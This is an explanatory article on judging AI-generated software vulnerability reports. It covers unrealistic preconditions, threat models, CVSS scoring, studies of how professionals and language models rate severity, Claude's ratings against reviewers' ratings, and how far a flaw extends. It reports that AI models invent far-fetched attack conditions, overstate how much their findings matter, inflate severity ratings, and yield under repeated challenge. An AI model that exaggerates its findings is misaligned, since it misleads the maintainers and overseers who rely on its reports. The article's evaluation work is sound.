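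- A web framework lets developers add headers, which are lines of technical information, to its responses. If a developer copies a visitor's input into a header unchecked, and the server software also ignores the standard and sends invalid characters, an attacker can insert headers of their own.
- A server reads signed cookies with cPickle, a Python tool that can run code hidden in the data. If the secret signing key leaks, an attacker can sign a malicious cookie and run code on the server.
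- An internal function fails on malformed text. The demonstration calls the function directly and so skips the checks that normally protect it.

Each of these things could happen, but only under the stated conditions. Somebody must first place the link in the folder or leak the key, and the headers become dangerous only if a developer ignores basic security practice. In defnull's experience, AI models invent such conditions most often when asked to find vulnerabilities in software that has no obvious ones. CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won’t stop the slop* reports that many submissions to GitHub also rely on unrealistic attack scenarios or concern issues that GitHub already lists as ineligible. Neither source gives a count, so it is unclear how common such reports are.

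To test such a report, defnull removes the conditions that are out of scope and then reassesses the harm. Suppose an AI system reports that anyone with a receptionist's password can read every booking at the hospital. If the stolen password is removed from the scenario, no harm is left, because receptionists are supposed to read every booking. The theft of a password would be serious, but changing the booking page would not fix it.

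There are two checks to make before removing a condition from the assessment. The first is to ask for a demonstration of the entire attack under realistic circumstances, or for an example of how the condition could arise, by accident or through an attacker. The second, for conditions that are insecure settings, is to confirm that the documentation is clear and the default is safe. If the software ships with the dangerous setting on, an ordinary user meets the condition without doing anything wrong, so it has to stay in the assessment.

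The cookie report is harder to dismiss than the other three. An attacker without the key can do nothing, so by the test the bug does no harm. But keys do leak. If the cookies held only plain text, someone with a leaked key might be able to log in as another user. Because the server reads the cookies with cPickle, that person can run any program on it. He makes an exception to the test for a real bug that makes another common one drastically worse. He would fix such a bug, though he thinks a public bug report is usually enough, without a CVE entry.

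It may therefore be better to keep the condition and ask what the attacker could do with it alone, and then what the reported flaw adds. The flaw adds nothing in the receptionist's case and a great deal in the cookie case. curl's maintainers reason similarly about attackers who already have access to the user's computer, since such attackers can probably do much worse things than attack curl.

Whether a condition is realistic also depends on where the software is used. A developer may picture a laptop with one careful owner, but the outpatient manager at a hospital knows that six receptionists share a computer, stay logged in all day, and work within arm's reach of queuing patients. She can't judge the code, but she can explain why her hospital shouldn't ignore a report just because "the attacker must already be at the keyboard."

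### Errors in published proofs

Mathematics has the same problem without any attackers. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how AI agents directed by the company's staff rewrote it in the language of the proof checker Lean, which exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as typing errors, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses. Axiom counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published record.

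All of these are real errors, because the printed text is wrong. But a proof is meant to establish a theorem, so how much an error matters depends on whether the theorem still follows. A reader can correct a misprint without losing anything. A missing hypothesis is harder to assess. Suppose a mathematician proves a formula that involves dividing by a number, but forgets to say that the number can't be zero. The formula alone doesn't show how serious the omission is, so a reader has to check where the formula is used. If every later use involves a positive number, the proof needs only a few extra words, but if a later step allows zero, that step fails.

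The most substantial error was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that helps show that the list is complete. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the 1986 proof depends on an assertion, and Axiom found counterexamples to it. The published proof therefore fails, but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues point to another route that avoids the faulty argument in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Mathematicians who used only the theorem don't need to change their results, but anyone who used the false assertion in other work would have to check that work again.

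A newspaper could truthfully report that AI had found errors in the longest proof in mathematics, but that would not mean the classification was wrong. Similarly, 45 reported vulnerabilities in curl do not amount to 45 ways to break into it.

### When "outside our threat model" is an excuse

Projects write their own threat models, so exhausted maintainers can reduce their work by promising to protect against less. In Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026), a maintainer who receives 20 to 40 security reports a week describes the job as mostly explaining that the reported behaviour is outside the threat model. After accepting too many weak reports, the maintainer would now rather push back too hard than let another false one through. The maintainer's method also favours rejection, because it involves challenging an AI assistant until it can write a long refusal or, more rarely,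 convinces the maintainer that the flaw is real. An AI model may give way under repeated challenge even when it was right, so a refusal produced this way is weak evidence that the report was wrong.

Stenberg also intends to decline more reports, on the grounds that the flaws do not hurt any users. Several things limit how far curl can take this. The maintainers' policy is to fix every known bug whatever its label, although eleven of the scanner's bugs were still waiting when Stenberg wrote. They also publish their verdicts and will reconsider one if someone objects convincingly. They cannot abolish the low-severity category, because the CVE programme has an appeals process, and if curl refuses an entry for an actual vulnerability, someone else will issue it.

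The label still matters to people who use the software. A company that installs only security updates may leave a bug labeled as ordinary in place for years, so a wrong label can hurt the company even if the maintainers fixed the bug within a week.

An outsider who suspects that maintainers are using the threat model as an excuse to dismiss a report can check when they wrote the relevant line. If they added it after the report arrived, they should be able to give a reason that would apply to other reports. A late addition doesn't prove bad faith, since the CNCF expects threat models to change as maintainers recognize more types of low-quality report. It advises reporters who think a threat model is wrong to start a discussion about it.

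Even an honest threat model can fail when attackers combine flaws. Suppose one report tells the hospital's developer that the booking page's hidden code contains the appointment numbers of everyone due that day. The developer dismisses it, reasoning that a number is useless without a password. A second report says that anyone with an appointment number can use the cancellation link in reminder emails without a password. The developer dismisses that too, reasoning that the numbers are too long and random to guess. Each dismissal relies on an assumption that the other report disproves, so anyone who opens the page can cancel every appointment that day.

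The preconditions test would make this worse if the developer applied it to each report separately. The attack in the second report requires knowing the appointment number, which looks unrealistic on its own, but the first report shows how an attacker can get it.

AI models have become better at finding such combinations. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reports that researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks saw models link seemingly low-severity flaws into workable attacks. CyberScoop reports that Cloudflare, which tested Mythos on 50 of its own code repositories, singled out its ability to chain exploits together. Neither company's account includes the number of chains that used flaws a project had already dismissed, so we can't judge from them how often dismissing a flaw turns out to be a mistake. Axios also reports that the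 testing company XBOW found that Mythos sometimes overstated how much its findings mattered in practice.

The manager could write down the assumption behind each rejection herself, such as "appointment numbers stay secret", and search the list whenever a new finding arrives. That would be more practical than treating every bug as a vulnerability in case it forms part of a chain. The 36 ordinary bugs that OSS Scanner found in curl make 630 pairs and 7,140 groups of three, and the bugs in most of these combinations are probably unrelated.

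### What a non-expert can look up

Someone who doesn't understand a flaw can still apply some parts of a written threat model, because they depend on facts that anyone can look up. Other parts require judgement even after the maintainers have written them down. curl's policy contains both:

| Question from curl's policy | What it takes to answer |
|---|---|
| Does the flaw occur in a released version? | Comparing version numbers |
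| Is the feature experimental and off by default? | Reading the documentation |
| Is the flaw only in curl's test code? | Looking up where the file belongs |
| Does a low- or medium-severity flaw affect only releases more than three years old? | Release dates, and somebody else's severity rating |
| Did the calling program use libcurl as documented? | Understanding both the manual and the program |
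| Is a memory leak small enough to ignore? | Knowing how programs use curl and what the leaked memory contains |
| Could the attacker already do something worse? | Knowledge of attacks and of the place where the software runs |

A non-expert can settle the first three questions, and the fourth once she has the rating. For the others, she can collect the facts but should leave the answer to a specialist. She can also ask the reporter which promise in the threat model the finding breaks. The CNCF suggests asking a language model the same question and giving it the threat model and the description of the flaw. She can check whether the line the language model quotes exists, but she may need a specialist to judge whether that line covers the flaw.

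If a finding clearly matches an exclusion on curl's list, she can rule it out as a vulnerability and record which line she relied on. A finding that matches none of them may still not be a vulnerability, because the list is explicitly incomplete. She should also read each entry to the end, because many contain exceptions. For example, curl doesn't treat transfers that never end as a security problem, but they may be one if the flaw gets around the usual protections against them.

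The hospital has no such list for its booking page. It could settle the original finding with a one-sentence promise: "Patients can open only their own bookings and those of people who have named them as a helper." The CNCF considers AI models good at drafting threat models, and the supplier's developers can judge whether the promise is technically feasible. But the manager knows that daughters book for their fathers, so she should help decide what the hospital promises.

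## Rating how severe the problem is

Suppose the hospital adopts that one-sentence promise. The booking page breaks it, so the flaw is a problem, and the outpatient manager now has to find out how bad it is. The AI system's report probably already includes a rating, such as "critical" or 9.8. She can't tell how much weight to give that rating until she knows how people assign them and how often two competent judges agree.

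### Eight answers and a formula

The number usually comes from CVSS, which belongs to FIRST, a US non-profit organisation that supports security incident teams. There is a newer version, 4.0, but many published scores still follow version 3.1. To produce a 3.1 base score, a rater answers eight questions about the flaw. All the answers except those about Scope have fixed weights:

| Question | Possible answers and their weights |
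|---|---|
| Attack Vector: how close must the attacker be? | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity: does success depend on conditions the attacker can't control? | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required: what access must the attacker already have? | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
| User Interaction: must somebody else do something first? | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
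| Scope: does the harm reach beyond what the faulty component's own access controls govern? | Unchanged, Changed |
| Confidentiality: how much can the attacker read? | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Integrity: how much can the attacker alter? | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Availability: how far can the attacker shut the system down? | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

If Scope is Unchanged, the calculation has four steps:

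1. Impact sub-score = 1 − (1 − Confidentiality) × (1 − Integrity) × (1 − Availability)
2. Impact = 6.42 × impact sub-score
3. Exploitability = 8.22 × Attack Vector × Attack Complexity × Privileges Required × User Interaction
4. Base score = Impact + Exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10

If Scope is Changed, the rater uses a different equation for impact, raises the weights for low and high privileges, and multiplies the total by 1.08. A flaw with no impact scores 0 whatever the other answers are. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical.

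The AI system might also find a second, much worse flaw in the hospital's website, one that lets anyone on the internet take over the booking server without logging in, read and change every booking, and switch the site off. The answers are Network, Low, None, None, Unchanged, High, High and High. The impact sub-score is 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.915, so the impact is 5.87. The exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8, so the flaw is critical.

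Then a colleague discovers that the faulty page opens only for the system's administrators. Privileges Required changes from None to High, and its weight falls from 0.85 to 0.27. The exploitability drops to 1.23, the sum to 7.11 and the score to 7.2, so the flaw is now high. The faulty code and the damage are the same as before, and only one fact about who can reach the page has changed. Even 7.2 may be too much. FIRST tells raters to count only what the attacker gains, and if administrators can already read, change and switch off everything, they gain nothing and the score is 0. (The same reasoning disposed of the stolen receptionist's password.)

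The original flaw lets any patient with an account read a stranger's booking. If the page shows only a time and a room number, Confidentiality is Low and the score is 4.3. If it shows "HIV clinic", a rater can justify High, because FIRST allows that rating when a small disclosure does direct and serious harm, and the score is 6.5. Both scores are labeled medium, so a manager who sees only that label would miss the difference.

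The base score assumes the "reasonable worst case" across all the places where people run the software, so FIRST doesn't intend it to be the final rating for a particular hospital. If an attack needs a particular configuration, the rater has to assume that configuration. An organisation can then calculate an optional environmental score from its own circumstances. Suppose the manager knows that a leaked booking could be catastrophic for some patients, such as the woman hiding from a violent former husband. She sets the confidentiality requirement to High, which multiplies the weight for Confidentiality by 1.5. The score for the "HIV clinic" page rises from 6.5 to 8.3, which is high. She doesn't need to read any code to make this adjustment, but the security consultant would have to ask her before making it.

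CVSS scores are less precise than their decimals suggest. FIRST's working group sorted real vulnerabilities into severity levels by judgement, then worked with Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until its scores roughly matched those levels. The group accepted deviations of half a point, so a combination of answers that it considered high can score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3. Scores of 8.9 and 9.0 have different labels, but the formula isn't precise enough to show that the flaws differ in severity.

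### How often professionals agree

FIRST intends the score to be the same no matter who assigns it. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* with 196 people who rate vulnerabilities at work and had used CVSS for an average of 6.5 years. Each read descriptions of four flaws and rated them with version 3.1. The researchers focused on three of the eight questions (Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope) and took the correct answers from FIRST's published examples.

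One of the flaws was stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants malicious code on a web page and the code runs in the browser of everyone who visits. FIRST says this attack requires action by someone other than the attacker, because the victim has to open the page. Only 58% of the raters said so, and random guessing would have given about 50%. In the booking server example, changing this answer from no to yes would lower the score from 9.8 to 8.8 and the label from critical to high.

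Raters had even more trouble with Scope. For each of the five flaws where the researchers examined it, about 60% of the raters chose Unchanged and 40% chose Changed, whatever the correct answer was. One participant commented, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Scope has since been dropped in Version 4.0, and raters now record the harm to the faulty system and to other systems separately.

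The raters' own judgments also changed over time. Nine months later, 59 of them re-rated two of the flaws they had originally rated, mixed in with two they had not seen. Of these raters, 68% changed the severity level of at least one flaw. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 67 (57%) stayed the same, 27 were higher and 24 were lower. The inconsistency was therefore mostly noise, with no clear tendency to rate higher or lower the second time.

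People who had used CVSS for longer were no more accurate, although an earlier study by Allodi and colleagues had found that accuracy rose with experience and that computer science students did worse than security specialists. People who said they consulted the official documents while rating were more accurate, but about 30% of the sample had never read them. Together, the personal factors measured explained only about 12% of the differences in accuracy, and the researchers blame the wording of the questions more than the people answering.

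These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement in everyday work. The researchers chose questions that experienced raters had already described as contentious, and participants worked alone from a short description. At work, more than half of them always or often have a colleague review their scores. But the flaws were common types, including the top three in a 2022 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses, and the median time for a rating at work is five minutes. An overseer who receives only one professional's score should consider that the severity level just above or below it may be correct.

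### Where language models go wrong

People disagree about severity in both directions, but language models tend to rate it too high. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) collected 240 reports from Huntr, a platform that pays outsiders who find flaws in AI software. The vendor and the reporter had agreed on all eight CVSS answers for each report. Feng, Li and Zhang compared the agreed scores with those from eight language models, using several styles of prompt.

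Without additional training, the most accurate model gave the correct severity level for 49.58% of the 240 reports. Always answering "Medium" would have scored 39.17%. Changing the prompt made little difference for the larger models. Additional training on other reports raised one small model to 56.25%, but the researchers regard that figure as optimistic because they chose the training settings using the same 240 reports.

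Every combination of model and prompt overrated at least 45% of the reports, and the worst overrated 91%. No combination underrated more than 48%. A combination could therefore have made both errors about equally often, so the bias may not have been equally strong in all of them. The bias was clearest for minor flaws. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly rated more than one of the benchmark's 25 low-severity reports.

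Feng and colleagues explain this by pointing out that a low score implies that no route to worse harm exists, and a bug report rarely contains evidence of that. A rater needs only one plausible route to serious harm to justify a high score. To justify a low one, the outpatient manager would have to establish, for example, that the page never shows the name of a clinic, that no other page accepts the appointment number as proof of identity, and that nobody can collect the bookings in bulk. The person who found the flaw had no reason to check any of this, and often earns more if the flaw is severe. A vendor can judge these questions better than a language model that reads only the report, because the vendor knows the program.

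To find out what the models were doing, the researchers examined their reasoning on four reports in depth, and identified three misreadings:

- The models took possible harm for demonstrated harm. One report described a flaw that lets an attacker overwrite files, and mentioned that the attacker might go on to install a program. The agreed answer for Confidentiality was None, because the flaw itself reveals nothing. Every model that gave a usable rating answered High.
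- They took the size of the damage for a change of Scope. FIRST's own example is a flaw in Microsoft Word through which an attacker can damage all the computer's system files. Scope is Unchanged, because Word and those files are under the same authority. All eight models answered Changed.
- They took missing information for the worst case. When a report did not say who could reach the faulty function, the models often noted the gap and then raised the severity.

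The first two misreadings contradict FIRST's instructions, which limit impact to an outcome the rater is confident an attacker can achieve and define Scope by authority. The third is more debatable, because FIRST tells raters to assume a reasonable worst case across environments. A model that assumes the worst about an unknown environment may be applying that rule too broadly rather than ignoring it. The evidence for all three is thin, because four reports can show that a misreading occurs but not how common it is.

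Most of these models are old. They include GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and several small models that a company can run on its own computers. Feng and colleagues did not run the full test on current models, but they did try Claude Opus 5.5 on four reports, three of which they had also examined in depth. It calculated every score correctly, whereas some older models had made arithmetic mistakes. It also answered the Word question correctly, though it may have remembered the example. But it still treated possible harm as demonstrated harm. One report showed that a user could change an account's email address without entering a password. Opus 5.5 reasoned that an attacker could then request a new password and take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. When the researchers rearranged the report to separate the reporter's claims from the observed effects, it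 scored the flaw 4.2.

The score of 6.1 may not have been too high. The agreed score on Huntr was 8.1, because the vendor and the reporter had counted the takeover too, while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave 3.5. The two published scores differed for three of the four reports that Opus 5.5 rated. When the reference scores are this uncertain, nobody can tell how much of a model's 50% error rate is due to the model. When professionals in Wunder's study rated the same flaws again, they gave the same severity level only 57% of the time, though the flaws had been chosen for being difficult. It may therefore be impossible for anyone to match another rater's scores perfectly.

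There are few other results on newer models. Feng and colleagues cite a study by Jafarikhah and colleagues in which GPT-5, a model from 2025, answered about 79% of the individual CVSS questions correctly from short database descriptions. A single wrong answer can change the severity level, and if the errors were independent, all eight answers would be right only 15% of the time. The largest body of evidence on recent models comes from people who have re-rated Claude's findings.

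### How other judges rated Claude's findings

Anthropic has published several comparisons between Claude's severity ratings and those of the security firms that review its findings, and outsiders have compared Claude's ratings with those of maintainers. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that contractors had chosen exactly the same level as Claude for 89% of 198 reports, and were within one level for 98%. A month later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave results for 1,752 findings that Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. In September, Garrity analysed the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports a smaller analysis by the security company Echo, which covers 27 findings with CVE entries. The results look contradictory:

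| Comparison | Findings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors, April (Carlini and colleagues) | 198 reports | Same level as Claude for 89% |
| Security firms, May (Anthropic) | 1,587 real findings that Claude rated high or critical | 68.9% still high or critical |
| Maintainers, September (Garrity) | Findings rated by both | High or critical: Claude 91.5%, maintainers 51.3% |
| Maintainers and independent scorers (Echo) | 27 CVE entries | Same level as Claude for 13 (48%) |
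| Security firms, November (Anthropic) | 1,868 reviewed findings | Same level as Claude for 88.0% |

The May figures show two kinds of failure. The reviewers, nearly all from the outside firms, judged 1,587 of the 1,752 findings to be real and 1,094 to be both real and high or critical. Of the failures, 165 (9.4% of all findings) were not real, and 493 (31.1% of the real findings) were real flaws that the reviewers rated medium or low. On its own, the overall success rate of 62.4% makes Claude look worse at finding flaws than it is, because three quarters of the failures were mistakes about severity.

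Garrity's percentages imply at least as much downgrading. The maintainers must have lowered at least 44% of Claude's high and critical ratings to below high, and the share is larger if they also gave high or critical ratings to findings that Claude had rated lower.

Part of the difference between the rows comes from which findings people reviewed. For the April comparison, Carlini and colleagues sent the contractors the most severe findings first. Reviewers confirmed fewer ratings in May, even though the measure was more lenient and counted a finding as confirmed if it fell from critical to high. By then, reviewers had probably moved on from the clearest cases to more doubtful ones.

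Selection has distorted the November figure even more. By May, reviewers had already lowered 493 of Claude's high or critical ratings to medium or low, but Anthropic's November table contains only 57 such cases. At least 436 are missing, unless reviewers later revised those ratings. The table covers only findings on Anthropic's disclosure ledger, which lists what it has reported or plans to report. Anthropic reports critical and high findings first, so findings that a firm has downgraded are less likely to appear. In the table, the firms agreed that 96% of the findings Claude rated high or critical belonged in those two levels. Adding back the missing 436 would lower that to about 74%.

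Agreement is also more likely when most findings get the same label. Claude rated 60% of the findings in the November table as high, and the firms rated 65% as high. If both had assigned labels at random in the same proportions, they would still have agreed on 46% of the findings. The firms upheld 1,079 of Claude's 1,128 "high" ratings, but only 170 of its 302 "critical" ones. In Echo's small sample, one of eight critical ratings was upheld. The 88% is therefore not a reliable guide for an overseer judging a finding that Claude has labelled "critical".

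In the November table, the firms rated the finding lower than Claude did in 169 cases and higher in 56. Selection can't explain these differences, because both ratings are of the same finding. Claude rates a finding before anyone has consulted the maintainers, who often have their own severity rules. Anthropic says the firms' ratings tend to be lower because they take some of this context into account.

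Two cases show what that context can be. The program Temporal runs long, multi-step jobs for many users and keeps each group's jobs in a separate area. Claude reported that someone in one area could interfere with jobs in another, and rated the flaw critical. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-DJBBBBPE · temporalio/temporal* (2026), Claude found the flaw by reading the code, and nobody had yet reproduced it by running the program. Temporal scored it 2.3, which is low. NVD's *CVE-2026-5199 Detail* lists the conditions for an attack: the attacker must already have an account with write access to the same cluster of servers and must know or guess the names of the victim's jobs, and the servers' internal components must have access across areas.

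That gap is partly an effect of the scoring system. Temporal used version 4.0. Carrying its answers over to version 3.1 as closely as possible gives a score of 4.2 or 4.9, depending on Scope. Both are medium, still far from critical. Temporal's own cloud service met the conditions when the attacker and the victim shared the same part of it, so they were not far-fetched.

The other case concerns MinIO, a program that stores files across several machines. Help Net Security reports that Claude rated the flaw critical, a security firm high, and MinIO medium. The attacker needs the secret credential that controls the whole cluster, and can only read data. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42600* (2026) gives a version 3.1 score of 4.9, with Privileges Required set to High. With None, the score would be 7.5, so the same single answer that moved the hospital's server from critical to high moves MinIO from high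 to medium. (Anthropic withdrew its own report in August, according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-BRQZSDGZ · minio/minio* (2026), and gave no reason there. The public advisory remains.)

The MinIO case fits Anthropic's explanation less well than the Temporal case does. The source code may not show how customers arrange their servers, but MinIO's own code checks the credential, so Claude could have taken it into account. Under CVSS version 3.1, a flaw that only lets an attacker read data can't score more than 8.6, even if the attacker needs no privileges. Claude either did not rate the flaw with CVSS or counted what an attacker might do later with the stolen data, the misreading that Feng and colleagues saw in Opus 5.5. Garrity regrets that Anthropic's ledger doesn't include the CVSS answers behind Claude's ratings. With them, an outsider could see which question the judges answered differently.

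The judges' interests could also explain why the firms downgrade fewer findings than maintainers do. Reporters gain money or reputation from severe flaws, and Anthropic gains publicity from a large number of them. Stenberg writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. Maintainers benefit from lower ratings, since a high one can force them to rush out a release. The firms work for Anthropic, so loyalty to their client would lead them to favor Claude's ratings. By May they had lowered the ratings of almost a third of the real findings, which counts against a strong effect of this kind, but a weaker one could still explain the difference.

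Differences in knowledge and differences in interests would each lead Claude to rate severity highest, the firms lower and the maintainers lowest, so telling the two explanations apart requires looking at individual cases rather than averages. The Temporal and MinIO downgrades rest on stated conditions that anyone with the right expertise can check against the software, which is good evidence that the maintainers knew or noticed something Claude had missed. If a maintainer lowers a rating without naming such a condition, self-interest is harder to rule out. A better test would be to give independent experts the maintainers' information without showing them either rating.

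### Why curl called a flaw high and not critical

On 15 September 2026, a researcher at Anthropic reported a flaw in curl (CVE-2026-92392) that the company's OSS Scanner had found. In one situation, curl kept using a piece of memory after releasing it, and a malicious server could exploit this to run its own code on the user's computer. The report included a complete reproducer, and curl's security team confirmed the flaw within hours.

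The curl maintainers gave a rating of high, rather than critical, to a flaw that could let a stranger run code on someone's computer, and Stenberg's *A UAF turned RCE* (2026) gives their reasons. The victim has to be uploading roughly the right amount of data to a server that the attacker controls and that the victim's computer still accepts as trustworthy. The attacker needs to know curl's internal design, and the computer's memory has to be arranged in a way that varies with the operating system, the versions of other software and the program using curl. Even then, there is very little room for the attacker's code. The maintainers think an attempt would most likely just crash the program and has only a slim chance of success.

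They responded to the "high" rating by shortening the release cycle from eight weeks to six so that the fix would reach users sooner. They did not release it immediately because rushing might have introduced new mistakes.

Almost anyone could have confirmed this flaw by running the reproducer, but very few people know enough about how memory behaves on many systems and how people use curl to have produced this rating. Each condition is a separate claim, so a non-expert can still follow the argument and could ask another specialist about each one, which she couldn't do if the rating were only "7.5".

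CVSS would probably have given the same severity level here. With Attack Complexity set to High, no privileges required, Unchanged Scope and the worst possible impact, the score is 8.1, or 7.5 if the upload counts as user interaction. But Attack Complexity has only two values, so a flaw that needs one awkward condition can get the same weight as a flaw that needs six unlikely ones.

curl publishes no CVSS scores. Stenberg says the maintainers don't think they can do a good job of it, and in *CVSS is dead to us* he begins his case with how widely people use curl, in countless environments. Gooding (2025) summarises the objection as one score not fitting all of them, and reports that the security team of the Go programming language has also distanced itself from CVSS. A base score has to assume a reasonable worst case. If billions of installations use a program, one of them will almost always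 be set up in a way that makes a flaw serious, so the worst case says little about the typical user.

The maintainers instead choose among low, medium, high and critical, using basic guidelines and often comparing a new flaw with ones they rated recently. They have done this for years, according to heise online's *Vulnerability assessment*. Since late October 2026 they have handled low and medium flaws in public, where anyone can object to a rating. Comparing new flaws with earlier ones keeps curl's ratings consistent with one another, at least if the maintainers remember earlier cases well. It doesn't help a company compare a flaw in curl with one in Temporal, which is what a common scale is for.

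When a project refuses to publish a severity score, government databases add their own. When curl announced a flaw called CVE-2023-27536 in March 2023, its maintainers rated it low. The NVD scored it 9.8. After Stenberg complained, the NVD lowered the score to 7.5, which still counts as high, and he replied that this was wrong too. Someone who looks up such a flaw will find two official ratings that are two levels apart. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the eight answers behind it, so the reader can at least compare those answers with the maintainers' reasons and see which condition the outside scorer left out. One participant in Wunder's study liked CVSS "for the questions it asks" but disliked the scoring.

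## Working out how far the problem extends

The colleague changed one digit and saw a stranger's booking, which shows that the page leaks at least one booking. The result would have been the same whether the page leaked eleven bookings or forty thousand. A severity rating doesn't measure how far the problem extends either. A CVSS base score includes a Scope metric, but the score is the same whether three hospitals run the faulty code or three thousand.

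A confirmed case is rarely typical. An AI system may try thousands of inputs and include only the one that triggered the fault in its reproducer. Estimating how far the problem extends requires checking cases that weren't chosen for being faulty.

### Versions, settings, installations and copies

The supplier's developers can begin by finding the first affected version. They keep every past revision of the program, so they can run the reproducer on old ones. If the first revision is safe and the thousandth leaks, they test number 500. If that one leaks, the fault entered in the first half, and they test number 250. Each test halves the range, so ten are enough to find the revision that introduced the fault.

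The method assumes that the fault stayed in the program once it had entered, and that the reproducer works on old versions. If the web address of the booking page changed last year, the script will fail on every older version, and those versions will look safe even though they haven't been tested. A developer should therefore read the change that the search ends on and check that it could have caused the leak.

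A system can contain faulty code without being exposed to the fault. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read a server's memory, including keys and passwords. The flaw was in the heartbeat feature, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. It arrived with OpenSSL version 1.0.1 in 2012, so servers on older versions were safe, as were servers whose administrators had left the feature out. About two thirds of active websites ran on server programs that commonly use OpenSSL, but in April 2014 the survey company Netcraft found the faulty feature on about 17.5% of sites with encrypted connections, or around half a million.

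The same narrowing applies to the booking system. Suppose the supplier has sold it to 60 hospitals, 44 of them have installed a faulty version, and 29 of those let patients log in from home. The first number comes from the sales records and the second from the release history. Only the hospitals can supply the third, because it depends on their settings. Open-source software often has no sales records, so researchers have to estimate the numbers. They can scan the internet for servers that reveal their version, though this misses machines behind a firewall. Download counts can be too high, because one company may download the same file a thousand times.

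The same mistake may also exist elsewhere in the code. A developer who forgot the ownership check on the booking page may have forgotten it on the page for downloading letters. To find out, the supplier can list every place in the code that opens a patient's record by number and look for the check in each. A text search finds only mistakes written the same way as the first. An AI model can look for versions written differently, but each hit is a new finding that somebody has to confirm.

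Finally, the manager needs to know how many patients' bookings strangers have already read. The manager can check the server's logs for any account that opened hundreds of bookings in a row. If the hospital keeps logs for 90 days and the flaw is two years old, a search that finds nothing covers only about an eighth of the time the flaw has existed.

### A weakness confirmed without its extent

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, but they named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so the public learned that the findings were real but not how far the problem extended.

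Two days earlier, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), had confirmed to journalists that the discovery was new, valid and related to algorithms in current use, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack needs a quantum computer. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Martin does not report how the NCSC had checked the mathematics.

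The companies say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so they affect every version of every program that uses one of the algorithms, however old or carefully written. The remedy is to replace the algorithm. Beyond that, the extent of the problem depends almost entirely on which algorithms are affected. Most encrypted web connections rely on RSA, elliptic curves or both, so the problem could affect anything from a small part of the internet to nearly all of it.

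Outsiders tried to work out the extent of the problem from clues. In guidance published on 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had told operators of sensitive government networks to find and remove several encryption methods. Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer, concluded from the NSA's documents in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, while RSA and a larger curve might be fine for now. His reading is plausible. But Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the listed methods were not approved for government use, so a method could be on the list because of an old rule rather than a new discovery.

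Soghoian collects further hints. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that one of these curves, P-256, was broken. This supports Valsorda only if the source had information that Valsorda lacked and was not repeating the same inference. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that the company had been briefed on the matter, and he advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. His advice is not evidence that both are affected, though it may be a sensible precaution.

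Two unnamed people told the Financial Times that the findings had not compromised RSA-2048, the version of RSA used in online finance, according to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). This fits Valsorda's reading, but it does not show that any other algorithm is broken.

Cryptographers call a system "broken" if any attack needs clearly fewer steps than the designers intended, even if the attack is still impractical. The best published attack on a 256-bit curve with an ordinary computer takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take a machine doing a billion billion steps a second about 11 trillion years. An attack with 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take that machine 40,000 years, and one with 2⁸⁰ steps would take two weeks. A cryptographer could call the curve broken in either case, but only the 2⁸⁰ attack would let anyone read a message. Johnson (2026) points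 out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that, as of 6 December, neither the companies nor the government had disclosed whether the new findings weaken the affected standards or crack them completely.

| Question | What an outsider could conclude by 6 December |
|---|---|
| Is there a real weakness? | Yes. Both companies, the US government and the NCSC confirm it. |
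| Does it affect the new post-quantum standards? | No, according to the companies that found it. |
| Does it affect RSA-2048? | Probably not, on the word of two unnamed people. |
| Does it affect 256-bit elliptic curves? | Possibly, on an inference and one unnamed source. |
| Who could carry out an attack? | Unknown. The NCSC does not expect criminals to manage it. |

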